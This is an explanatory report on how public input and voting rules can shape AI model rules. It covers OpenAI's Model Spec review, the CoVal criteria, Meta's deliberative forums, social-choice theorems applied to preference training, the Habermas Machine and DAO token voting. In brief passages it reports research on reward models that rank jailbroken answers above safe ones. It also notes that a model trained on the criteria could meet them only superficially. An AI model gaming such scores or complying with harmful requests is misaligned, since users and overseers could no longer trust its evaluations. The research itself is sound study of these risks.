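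OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose a change and that people from several departments approve the final version. In the 2025 review, staff weighed participants' preferences against safety policy, practical constraints and changes already under way. They also distinguished clarifications of existing principles from changes to the principles themselves. The Model Spec ranks its rules by authority, and OpenAI was less likely to accept changes to higher-ranking rules.

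Two summaries from the time, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), give the same account of the main decisions. The last column of the table shows the rules in the 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025).

| Proposal | OpenAI's decision | Rule in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is acceptable | Adopted | Allowed for any topic, politician or party, unless it exploits the traits of a particular person or group |
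| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Rejected because of the risk of individual targeting on a large scale | Forbidden, and neither users nor developers can override the rule |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred for more research and product work | Restricted, though OpenAI was exploring ways to allow it |

The adopted change was small. According to OwnYourAI, the earlier text already allowed general persuasive political content, and the new text defined the audience and added that the topic didn't matter. The October version also has guidance on indirect expressions of suicidal intent and an example in which the model criticises conversion therapy as unscientific. Both match what participants wanted, but they may have come from other work at the company.

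OpenAI had a reasonable case for rejecting tailored political content. Suppose a 41-year-old father asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. He may well prefer an answer written for someone like him, and so may anyone ranking answers to that request alone. But if the model complies, a campaign can pose as him to get a message designed to manipulate men like him. So OpenAI has the model offer general arguments, plus information on the subjects he cares about. Separately, OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* bar users from producing individualised campaign messages for distribution, even if a person checks each one.

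The study couldn't show whether participants would have accepted this reasoning, because they never reviewed the final proposals. OpenAI acknowledges that it may have misinterpreted what they meant, and that they judged answers without weighing one principle against another. It could have sent participants the shortlist with its objections and asked again. This was practical, since 685 of them returned for a later study.

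### The reasons behind the rankings

A ranking records which answer someone preferred but not why. In the same study, OpenAI asked participants what a good answer should do. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned the replies into a dataset of 986 requests and around 15,000 criteria. For each request, participants rated six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add and rate their own.

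A developer can use these criteria to score a new answer. Each criterion that the answer meets contributes

mean rating × n^(1/4),

where n is the number of people who rated it. The total is then divided by the highest score any answer could achieve.

The fourth root gives widely rated criteria only slightly more weight. If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 4, it contributes 4 × 2 = 8. Participants didn't see each other's criteria, so each criterion a participant wrote has only its author's rating. If that rating is 10, the criterion contributes 10 × 1 = 10. One person with a strong opinion can therefore outweigh 16 with a mild one. This protects unusual concerns, but it also gives more influence to people who rate everything at 10.

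The full dataset, CoVal-full, keeps criteria that contradict each other. A condensed version, CoVal-core, usually keeps four criteria per request. Language models, combined with human review, merged similar criteria and picked the highest rated ones that seemed compatible. Hitzig and colleagues warn that CoVal-core often reflects the dominant views among participants.

The losses are clearest in the request about not hiring women. In the full list, one criterion requires a clear moral objection to discrimination and another requires a neutral tone that doesn't scold the user. The condensed list omits both. Under it, the model should warn about legal penalties, challenge the stereotype, mention the business case for women in leadership and avoid encouraging job advertisements aimed at men. These instructions are sensible, but they don't address the difficult question of whether the model should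 tell the manager that he is doing something wrong. Similarly, the condensed list for a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal omits both a criterion against religious commentary and one in favour of explaining the Islamic context.

Choosing compatible criteria requires judgement. In one example, a parent asked for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The condensed list requires the model to avoid expressing personal opinions, but also to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would agree with the second requirement, but it is hard to call neutral. Both models were nevertheless scored as meeting both criteria.

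Hitzig and colleagues report a follow-up study that tested whether the scores predict what people prefer. It covered 140 of the requests and involved 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part before. Each participant ranked three answers: an earlier favourite, a version rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a version rewritten only to be more helpful and clear.

| Measure | Result | Expected by chance |
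|---|---|---|
| How often an individual preferred the answer with the higher score | A little over 60% | 50% |
| How often the scores put a pair of answers in the same order as the crowd's average ranking | 75% (full) and 76% (condensed) | 50% |

The second result is higher because averaging removes individual disagreement. If 65% of people prefer answer A to answer B, a score that favours A matches the group's average preference but only 65% of individual preferences, which is the most any single score could match. A result of a little over 60% may therefore be fairly close to the limit for such divisive requests.

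The two versions ranked pairs of answers the same way about 90% of the time, so condensing the criteria barely affected the predictions. Condensing them could still have lost a lot, because both measures reward matching the majority, and someone in a minority of 20% hardly affects either.

On the original answers, participants' full criteria matched the crowd's order for only 61% of pairs. Oddly, the Model Spec Ranker did better, agreeing with people about 80% of the time. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but the gap is another reason to suspect that the ranker already reflected what people tend to like.

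OpenAI's current models scored above 50% on both versions, so on average they met at least two of the four condensed criteria. An internal version of GPT-5 that complies more often with harmful requests scored lowest. Hitzig and colleagues recommend using the scores mainly for diagnosis and research, because a model trained to maximise them might learn to meet the criteria only superficially. They do not commit OpenAI to training on the criteria.

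### Meta's Community Forums

Meta asks people about policies instead of individual answers, and gives them time to think. In October 2023, it worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, to hold a Community Forum on how chatbots should treat their users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla et al., 2024) covers 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States.

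The method, called deliberative polling, measures opinion before and after an informed discussion. Participants completed a survey, then read briefing materials with arguments for and against 38 proposals. They discussed the proposals in small online groups and put questions to experts with competing views. Software ran the groups, managing the queue of speakers and prompting people who hadn't spoken. Participants took the survey again afterwards, as did 1,108 people who had expressed interest but hadn't been invited. Comparing the two groups makes it possible to separate the effect of the discussion from other causes.

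Chang and colleagues consider the results representative of each country. They weighted the sample by age, gender and education, but only about 9% of the people the polling company first interviewed took part. Weighting can't fully correct for differences between people who are willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots and those who aren't, and around 60% of participants had already used one. Users and non-users generally held similar views, which is reassuring.

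Support for some of the main statements changed as follows.

| Statement | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has a positive impact | 78% → 82% | 56% → 61% | 66% → 75% | 50% → 54% |
| Chatbots should use past conversations even if the user isn't informed | 42% → 30% | 34% → 25% | 45% → 38% | 44% → 34% |
| Chatbots should use past conversations if the user is informed and can delete them | 77% → 83% | 78% → 81% | 75% → 88% | 67% → 78% |
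| Chatbots should offer friendly companionship only, not romance | 73% → 78% | 78% → 78% | 70% → 77% | 68% → 73% |
| Informed users should be free to use chatbots in any way, including for romance | 38% → 38% | 26% → 37% | 30% → 37% | 37% → 37% |

Discussion seems to have made participants both more positive about AI and stricter about consent. The share of German participants who knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate also rose from 40% to 60%. On other subjects, participants moved towards a compromise. For example, fewer wanted a chatbot to announce that it was a bot in every reply, and more wanted an occasional reminder.

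Even after a weekend of discussion, the answers depended heavily on wording. In Brazil, 78% of participants wanted chatbots limited to friendly companionship, yet 64% thought users should be free to interact with them however they liked within the law. At least 42% must have supported both. A company could therefore cite the results to justify either permitting or forbidding romantic chatbots. Participants could have resolved the contradiction themselves if the organisers had shown them both results and asked which should take priority.

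OpenAI's method avoids some of this ambiguity because people rank complete answers. But its participants worked without the discussion and expert advice that might have alerted them to risks such as political manipulation. A better review would probably combine the two. People could discuss competing versions of a rule while looking at the answers each would produce.

### Whether companies act on the results

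Broxmeyer (2024) explains in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that Meta published the forum's results so that other companies, researchers and governments could use them. Publication also lets outsiders compare Meta's chatbots with what participants wanted, but it doesn't oblige Meta to change anything. Before the results came out, a company representative told Democracy Technologies that Meta's commitment was real but the company was still working out how to bring this kind of input into its systems.

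Meta keeps a public list of its forums, where, as of March 2026, it credited them with only one product change. This was "mute assist", a tool that automatically detects speech in the public worlds of Horizon, its virtual reality platform, and it came from an earlier forum on bullying in the metaverse. Meta says its forums on generative AI inform its decisions, but does not name a chatbot rule or model that changed as a result. It also says that forums often deal with long-term questions, so their influence may take time to appear.

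The forums have continued, with smaller samples. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) covers an October 2024 forum of 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa on AI agents, which perform actions on a user's behalf. In November 2025, an "industry-wide" forum asked 503 people in India and the United States how companies should use agents and where users find them most valuable.

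OpenAI has been more open than Meta about what it did with the public's views, since it published both the changes it adopted and the ones it didn't. Even so, there are few recorded cases of companies adopting public input. OpenAI clarified a rule on political content, and Anthropic added one principle on disability rights after its American exercise. Neither company was required to make its change, and either might have made it without the public's input. Revising the rules also doesn't immediately change the model. OpenAI says that its released models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training can lag behind updates.

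A company could make its response easier to judge by committing to terms before it consults the public. For example, it could promise that any proposal with two-thirds support in every participating country will take effect within six months unless the company publishes a specific safety or legal objection. That would put the process at L2 on the Democracy Levels. Under such a rule, OpenAI could still have refused tailored political content, and probably should have, but it would have had a harder time justifying the delay of a popular change simply because the product wasn't ready.

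## How conflicting preferences are combined

A company's promise to adopt whatever the public decides means little until the company has said how it will count the votes. Suppose 100 people rank three answers a chatbot could give. Fifty-one of them rank the answers A, B, C, and the other 49 rank them B, C, A. A majority therefore prefers A to both B and C. The Borda count, a voting rule that gives an answer two points for each person who ranks it first and one for each person who ranks it second, instead selects B, with 149 points to A's 102.

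| Answer | Points from the 51 | Points from the 49 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 102 | 0 | 102 |
| B | 51 | 98 | 149 |
| C | 0 | 49 | 49 |

B wins easily. Neither result is a mistake, since most people rank A first but 49 rank it last, while nobody ranks B last.

The winner can depend on the list of answers as well as the rule. Without C, a first place is worth one point, and A beats B by 51 to 49 under the Borda count too. Offering C changes the winner even though nobody ranks it first. Whoever picks the rule or the answers can therefore decide a close vote, and Anthropic made such a choice when it used group-aware consensus. Organisers ought to settle both the rule and the answers before anyone votes.

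### What preference training does with disagreement

Developers who train on preference feedback rarely think of themselves as choosing a voting rule. They usually fit a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a reward, u, and assumes that people choose between two answers with these probabilities:

P(a beats b) = exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b)))

The predicted probability that a person chooses one answer over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen, and if a's reward is higher by 1, a has about a 73% chance. Training finds the rewards that make people's actual choices most likely.

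This formula treats disagreement as noise around a single scale of quality. That is reasonable for one person who is sometimes inconsistent, but less so for two groups who want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when choices depend on something missing from the model's input, such as who is choosing, the model ranks answers by the average share of comparisons they win, the same order as a Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a model that can assign any reward to any answer.

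In the example, B wins 49% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, an average of 74.5%. A averages 51% and C 24.5%. Preference training would therefore push the chatbot towards B, even though most people prefer A and nobody decided to use the Borda count.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical chatbot that advises American students on university admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Suppose 80% of users each lose 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grants, and the other 20% each gain 10. Mentioning the grants has an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but users prefer the answer without them in 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave them out.

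Pooling judgements that people made for different purposes causes similar problems. In one public dataset, some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on this dataset and measured how often each one scored a jailbroken answer above a safe one. This happened 3.7% of the time with the model trained only on harmlessness judgements, and 25.1% with the model trained on both kinds. They then trained a version that estimates a range of rewards for each answer, where a wide range signals disagreement. Judging answers by the low end of the range, which in effect favours answers that hardly anyone strongly dislikes, cut the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

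### Two impossibility theorems

A different voting rule would solve some of these problems but not all of them. Arrow's theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951, concerns rules that turn several people's rankings of three or more alternatives into one collective ranking. No such rule can meet all four of these conditions:

- It accepts every possible combination of rankings and always produces a complete and consistent one. If it puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C.
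- If everyone prefers A to B, it puts A above B.
- Its order for A and B depends only on how people rank those two, whatever they think of C.
- It has no dictator, a person whose preferences always prevail.

Majority rule fails the first condition. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) give an example with 23 voters who prefer A to B by 12 to 11, B to C by 13 to 10, and C to A by 15 to 8. These majorities form a cycle, and three well-known voting rules each pick a different winner. The Borda count picks C. Instant runoff, which eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places, picks A. Ranked pairs, which here drops the narrowest majority, picks B. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) attributes the impossibility to cycles like this one.

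*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) concludes from Arrow's theorem that there is no unique voting rule for training AI on human feedback while treating every rater equally. This is too strong if it means that no rule can treat raters equally, because the Borda count does. The Borda count violates a different condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that the ranking of two answers not depend on which other answers are included. Conitzer and colleagues describe giving up this condition as the general way to avoid dictators, but it lets an AI developer affect which answer wins by choosing what to compare it with. Arrow's theorem also applies only to rules that use nothing but rankings. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) points out that rules can avoid dictatorship if they use richer information that is comparable between people, such as how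 much each person would benefit.

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies to voting rules that accept any combination of rankings, pick a single winner without using chance, and allow at least three alternatives to win. Under any such rule without a dictator, a voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences.

The 51 people who like A best have this temptation under the Borda count. If they all falsely rank C above B, A gets 102 points, C gets 100 and B gets 98, so A wins. This is risky, because C comes within two points of winning even though all 100 people think it is worse than B.

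Even where the theorem applies, people might vote honestly, or know too little about other people's votes to gain from lying. The theorem doesn't apply to a majority vote between two answers, where honesty is always best. Drawing one person's ballot at random also gives voters no reason to lie, though few people would accept rules for a model that were chosen this way.

### How far training can fall short

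Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) ask in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* whether preference training meets two basic standards. Pareto optimality requires the trained model to rank one answer above another if everyone does. Pairwise majority consistency requires it to follow the majority on every pair, whenever those majorities form a consistent ranking that the model can express. The Borda result in the opening example fails the second standard, since the majorities there form the consistent ranking A, B, C.

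Ge and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry model can fail both standards if its rewards are linear, meaning that each answer's score is a weighted sum of its features. Their counterexample has six answers with two features each, and two groups of voters who disagree about most of the answers but agree that one is slightly better than another that is almost identical. The model has only two weights, and the weights that best fit the contested comparisons put those two answers in the wrong order.

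Their alternative first counts how many other answers each answer beats in a majority vote. It fills the first place in the ranking with the highest-scoring answer that the model can put there without contradicting a unanimous preference, then fills each later place the same way. This rule meets both standards and is reasonably quick to compute.

The counterexample shows that these failures can happen, but not how often they do. Reward models are usually neural networks, which can be more flexible than linear models. Ge and colleagues cite earlier work that found that Bradley-Terry respects unanimous preferences when rewards are unrestricted. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers another algorithm for linear models. This algorithm violated the two standards less often than Bradley-Terry on synthetic and real preference data.

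A method can meet both standards and still do little for people's welfare. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss as a ratio that they call distortion:

distortion = best achievable average benefit / average benefit under the method

A method's overall distortion is this ratio in the worst case. Benefits run from 0 to 1, and each person chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model. The parameter β sets how reliably people choose what benefits them more. At β = 5, someone who would gain 0.2 more from one of two answers picks that answer 73% of the time.

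If each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

which is about 2.5 at β = 5. This is because comparisons reveal little about how strongly people feel. Suppose 9% of people gain 1 from a particular answer and nothing from the rest, while the other 91% gain nothing from that answer and 0.04 from each of the rest. Every answer then wins about half its comparisons, so the data can't show which one is special. But the special answer has an average benefit of 0.09, compared with about 0.036 for the others.

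Standard preference training has a worse guarantee. At β = 5 its distortion could be as high as 6.4, even assuming that training can change the model freely. Developers normally limit how far a model can move from its original version, and under this limit the worst-case distortion grows exponentially with β. Nash learning from human feedback keeps distortion to about 2.5 with or without the limit. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons, and doesn't assign rewards.

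A method with a better worst-case guarantee can still give a worse result in a particular case. In the opening example, if everyone reliably picks the answer they prefer, Nash learning chooses A and standard training chooses B. If people value their first, second and third choices at 1, 0.5 and 0, the average benefit is 0.51 for A and 0.745 for B. Gölz and colleagues prove what can happen in the worst case but don't estimate how much any existing model loses. They note that the same mathematics applies to Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks AI models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' choices. The top-ranked AI model may therefore not be the one that benefits its users most on average.

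### Incentives to exaggerate

A developer could learn more by asking people how strongly they feel. But people could then gain influence by exaggerating, unless stronger votes use up more of a person's voting credits, as they do in quadratic voting. Ordinary preference training already rewards exaggeration. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that when a developer pools comparisons anonymously, the more raters exaggerate the strength of their preferences, the more they gain. For example, someone who slightly prefers short answers, and would honestly choose them 70% of the time, does better by choosing them every time.

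*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in the worst case, a single rater can make the result of an existing training method almost arbitrarily bad by claiming to care a great deal about a feature that matters to nobody. Ruling out manipulation can also reduce welfare. With k raters, any method that always makes honesty the best policy can achieve at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare in the worst case.

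One proposed compromise uses medians. The developer separately estimates how much weight each rater gives each feature, takes the median weight for each feature, and allows cautiously for errors in the estimates. Suppose five raters give brevity weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the last rater claims a weight of 100 instead, the average rises from 3 to 22, but the median is still 3. Raters therefore have little to gain from lying, and the resulting model approaches the best possible one as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow.

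The guarantee assumes that training can adjust each feature independently. This is a demanding assumption, because making an answer shorter usually makes it less thorough too. The developer also has to record who made each comparison. This is a reasonable requirement for resisting manipulation, but it means the developer holds a profile of each rater's values.

### A deployed model as a voting rule

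Bachmann and colleagues apply voting theory to everything a model does after release. They write a deployed model as

f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y,

where X is a user's request, each P is one stakeholder's stated preferences, and Y is the model's answer. For any given request, f is a social choice function, a rule that picks one alternative on the basis of people's preferences. In their example, a chatbot helps secondary school students find university courses. Education authorities want it to cover both public and private institutions, parents' associations want information about scholarships, and each university wants to feature prominently. Many current models take no account of such preferences, which Bachmann and colleagues suggest may be even more extreme than a dictatorship.

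Writing a model this way lets outsiders test it against standards from voting theory. Anonymity requires a rule to treat everyone alike, but even a model that ignores everyone's preferences meets it. Participation, a more useful standard, requires that people never get a worse result by stating their preferences than by staying silent. No complex model will meet this standard every time, so Bachmann and colleagues would count the failures over a large set of requests.

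They suggest another simple test, comparing a model's answers with and without stakeholders' input. If everyone prefers the answers without it, something has gone wrong. Anthropic could have run a similar test by asking the participants in its constitutional exercise to compare the two models' answers without knowing which was which.

It may take many answers to tell whether a chatbot is fair. One answer that omits a small university proves little, but a chatbot that keeps omitting small universities with suitable courses is treating them unfairly. Under proportionality, a common standard of fairness, a group that makes up 10% of stakeholders should be able to influence at least 10% of the decisions.

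Bachmann and colleagues also match the stages of development to voting problems that researchers have already studied.

| Stage | What stakeholders decide | Matching voting problem |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Which measures a model must pass, and at what level | Electing a small set of measures; taking the median of proposed thresholds |
| Training data | The mix of data types, and which types to exclude | Dividing a fixed total between options |
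| Labelling | The label for each example | Voting to find a correct answer, or keeping the split between annotators |
| Architecture | One design from those that would work | Electing a single winner, or letting groups veto designs |
| Fine-tuning | The principles in a constitution | Electing a set of winners that represents different groups |
| Use after release | The mix of sources the model consults | Dividing a fixed total, with vetoes |

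A majority vote may help find the correct answer when annotators are deciding whether a scan shows a tumour. It can do harm when the question has no single correct answer. If annotators are deciding whether a joke is offensive, for example, a 60-40 split may be the most accurate label available, and a majority vote would discard the views of the 40%.

The framework is still a proposal, and applying it would be difficult. An auditor has to know which of two answers each stakeholder prefers. Bachmann and colleagues would infer this from reward models or written principles, so errors in either would carry over into the audit. They also accept that some stakeholders deserve more weight than others. They want a democratic process to set the weights, but that process would need its own voting rule.

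### Separate models for different groups

The methods described so far assume that everyone must get the same answer. Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to make AI serve people with different values instead of a single average person. The simplest way is to train several models. In the opening example, one model could answer A for the 51 people who like it best and another could answer B for the other 49, so everyone would get their first choice.

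Someone still has to divide people into groups, and each group may have a minority of its own. The admissions chatbot could serve low-income students better if it knew who they were, but they might not want to reveal their income. The communities that wrote constitutions for their own chatbots hardly used the chatbots, so people may not value a group's model enough to justify its cost. When a model's answers affect other people, giving each group what it wants can harm people outside the group.

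A single model can also give more than one answer. Conitzer and colleagues suggest rules that select a few representative answers, which the model could list together, or rules that set how often it gives each one. Listing several views suits a controversial political question. Varying the answer at random is harder to defend, since a user who wants one answer would get another about half the time. Random variation makes no sense for dangerous requests, because a model that explains how to make a weapon in 49% of conversations is hardly safer than one that always does.

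### Deliberation and the Habermas Machine

Voting rules and separate models take people's preferences as given, but in deliberation people may change their minds or come up with an answer that wasn't among the original options. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Groups of about five people in the United Kingdom considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, without speaking to each other directly.

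1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts many statements that the group might support.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings using a voting rule under which near-identical drafts don't split the vote.
5. Participants rank a set of the drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
6. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements, and the group votes again.

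*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the Schulze method as an example of such a voting rule. In the opening example, it would pick A, the last choice of 49 people. The later steps might help those 49 people, since they could explain what was wrong with A and the system could draft a fourth answer. The paper also reports that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to people's support for the statements.

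In 75 groups, participants compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, and they preferred the machine's 56% of the time. This is a modest lead over mediators who had some training and were promised a bonus but weren't professionals. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

Groups tended to agree more after the mediated process. Tessler and colleagues measured the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, which is 0 for an even split and 100 for unanimity. The gap grew by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read each other's opinions showed no such change, so the mediation seems to have mattered. AI may not have been necessary, because views also converged in rounds that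 the human mediator won.

On average, minorities made up 29% of the members of divided groups. Tessler and colleagues estimated the weight of minority opinions by measuring where each text fell between the two sides. The weight was 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones, so the criticisms influenced the text. People's own opinions still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

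A virtual assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the British population, produced similar results. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while opinions on Brexit didn't change. The assembly didn't hear from experts, and the machine doesn't check facts, so a group that starts out misinformed may agree on something false.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an objection from the researcher Volpe, who argues that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. People in a group might understand each other better and still disagree, which the system would count as a failure. Tessler and colleagues considered a similar worry in 2024. They argue that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account without sharing every view in it.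 Such a statement would be enough for a public report, but a model's rules also have to determine what the model does. A statement that only describes both sides leaves that decision to the developer.

Minorities also have no formal guarantee of influence. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) argues that a mediator should protect their influence in every possible discussion, not just on average, and asks whether a sample of 16 drafts is enough when the number of possible statements is practically unlimited. The second model may also predict some people's votes less accurately, perhaps because they write in non-standard English. Tessler and colleagues' 2026 paper suggests letting participants see and correct the votes predicted for them.

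All of this would be harder to check with larger groups. The experiments used groups of at most five people, and optimising for the approval of 1,000 could produce bland statements or opinions that nobody expressed. Tessler and colleagues propose splitting 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements ten at a time until one remains. People could inspect every intermediate statement, but a view held by one person at each table might disappear in the first round despite having 100 supporters.

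Because reading and writing still take up people's time, *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. Taking part would then require much less time, but people who don't join the discussion themselves have less chance to change their minds, and the outcome depends even more on predictions of what they want. A developer that used its own models as mediator and representatives in a process about how those models should behave would have considerable influence over the result, even if it had promised to carry out whatever the group decided.

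## Token voting and decentralized autonomous organizations

A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) uses blockchain programs to count its members' votes and, where possible, carry out the result. This is meant to spare members from relying on someone's promise to do so. Most of the evidence about DAOs comes from financial services such as lending and trading, where members decide about money and software. Few DAOs have made decisions about an AI model.

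### One proposal from draft to execution

Suppose a DAO runs a chatbot, and one member wants to spend 50,000 tokens from the treasury (the DAO's shared funds) on recordings of a regional dialect and then retrain the chatbot on them. Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, describe the procedure that most major DAOs have adapted from a lending service called Compound. Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026), in *Systematizing DAO Governance*, also cover the informal stages that come before it. The proposal would go through roughly these steps:

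1. The member posts the idea on a forum and may hold a non-binding vote to see whether it has support.
2. Someone with enough votes submits a formal proposal. It contains the code that will run if the proposal passes, which here is a payment of 50,000 tokens.
3. After a short delay, the program records how many votes each account has, so buying tokens later makes no difference. Members have several days to vote for or against, or to abstain.
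4. The proposal passes if it wins a majority and the vote reaches the quorum, a minimum level of participation. If the quorum is 400,000 tokens, a result of 300,000 to 20,000 isn't enough.
5. The approved code waits in a timelock, a fixed delay during which anyone can inspect it.
6. The code runs and the tokens move, unless someone with the power to cancel it does so first.

In many DAOs this power belongs to a security council, a small group that can overturn a decision if enough of its members sign. A timelock offers little protection without a body like this, because people who spot a harmful proposal have no way to stop it. In May 2023, for example, an attacker copied a proposal at Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency comes from, and hid extra code in the copy to drain funds from the treasury.

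A council also weakens the promise that voters have the final say, because it can overrule them. How much this matters depends on whether the council can only block decisions or also make its own, and on whether the voters can replace it.

The last step only pays for the recordings, and an engineer still has to retrain the chatbot.

### Voting rules and delegation

Most DAOs use token-weighted voting, with one vote per token. Supporters argue that the people who have invested most will lose most from a bad decision, so they have good reason to vote carefully. That is reasonable for a shared treasury but less so for an AI model, which may mostly affect people who own no tokens. For example, an investor who has never used a hiring model may have thousands of votes on how it screens job applicants who have no vote.

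In quadratic voting, each extra vote on a question takes more credits than the last. One vote takes 1 credit, two take 4 and three take 9, so people cast a third vote only if it is worth another 5 credits to them. If everyone starts with the same number of credits and can spend them on several questions, the votes show how much people care about each question. A simpler version for blockchains gives each account votes equal to the square root of its tokens. If people keep their tokens after voting, this version doesn't measure how much they care and only reduces the advantage of holding more tokens.

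Under conviction voting, support for a proposal gains weight the longer people keep their tokens behind it. In a typical design, support reaches half its full weight after a set period and three-quarters after two, so if the period is three days, 100 tokens count as 50 after three days and 75 after six. This makes a sudden takeover harder, but the delay would make it a poor way to decide whether to suspend a dangerous model. It also doesn't reduce inequality between token holders, since someone with ten times as many tokens still has ten times the influence after the same wait.

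Members can also delegate their votes to someone else while keeping their tokens. This helps people who have no time to study proposals, and a delegate who understands training data could represent thousands of people who don't. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) argues that delegation should raise turnout in theory but in practice often worsens inequality and gives votes to delegates whose interests differ from those of the token holders. Pahari (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, also concludes that delegation helps to concentrate votes, as do staking and the requirement to register tokens before voting, although DAOs introduced all three to improve security or participation.

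### Splitting tokens between wallets

In a hypothetical vote, 100 people hold 10,000 tokens between them, and all of them vote. Twenty hold 400 tokens each, together 80% of the total, and the other 80 hold 25 each.

| Voting rule | Votes of the 20 large holders | Votes of the 80 small holders | Large holders' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-weighted | 20 × 400 = 8,000 | 80 × 25 = 2,000 | 80% |
| Quadratic, one wallet each | 20 × 20 = 400 | 80 × 5 = 400 | 50% |
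| Quadratic, 16 wallets for each large holder | 20 × 16 × 5 = 1,600 | 80 × 5 = 400 | 80% |

A wallet is a blockchain account, and anyone can open as many as they like. Under quadratic voting, a holder with 400 tokens in one wallet gets 20 votes. If they put 25 tokens in each of 16 wallets, they get five votes from each, or 80 in total. In general, splitting tokens equally between n wallets multiplies the holder's votes by √n.

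If each large holder used 400 wallets instead of 16, with one token in each, together they would have 8,000 of the 8,400 votes, or about 95%, a larger share than under token-weighted voting. The small holders could split their tokens too, but once every wallet held one token, everyone's share of the votes would be the same as under token-weighted voting.

Charging a fee for each wallet seems like an obvious solution, but Bennett and colleagues prove that it doesn't solve the problem. If each wallet costs c tokens to set up and use, the best strategy is to leave c tokens in each one. Ignoring rounding and any one-off costs, someone with A tokens then gets

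A / (2√c)

votes. Someone with twice as many tokens still gets twice as many votes, as under token-weighted voting. With a fee of 4 tokens, a large holder in the example could open 50 wallets and cast 100 votes. Even with a fee of 100 tokens, which no small holder could afford, a large holder would do slightly better with two wallets (20 votes) than with one (about 17).

Bennett and colleagues estimated the cost of an attack as the cost of matching all the votes cast, using the ten most recent proposals at each of five large DAOs. At Uniswap, a trading service, the average was about $303 million under token-weighted voting but only $75,000 under quadratic voting if the attacker split the tokens among wallets in the best way. The same $75,000 in one wallet would have bought 0.4% of the votes needed. The calculation assumes that nobody else turns out to resist the attack, but the gap is so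 large that extra turnout would probably not close it. Without identity checks, quadratic voting can therefore be far easier to capture than token-weighted voting, the rule it is supposed to improve on.

Quadratic voting therefore needs a reliable way to stop one person from voting as several. Existing systems scan people's bodies, examine their social connections or collect evidence from their other accounts. These checks can invade privacy and exclude people who can't or won't enrol. People can also sell their credentials. To use 16 wallets, a large holder would need to buy credentials from 15 other people, so the checks work only if those credentials cost more than the vote is worth to the holder.

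Another option is to require a majority under both quadratic and token-weighted voting. An attacker with few tokens would then fail, but in the example the 20 large holders could block any proposal. An organisation that knows who its members are, such as a union or a hospital, could use quadratic voting more safely than an anonymous DAO.

### Inclusive.AI's experiment

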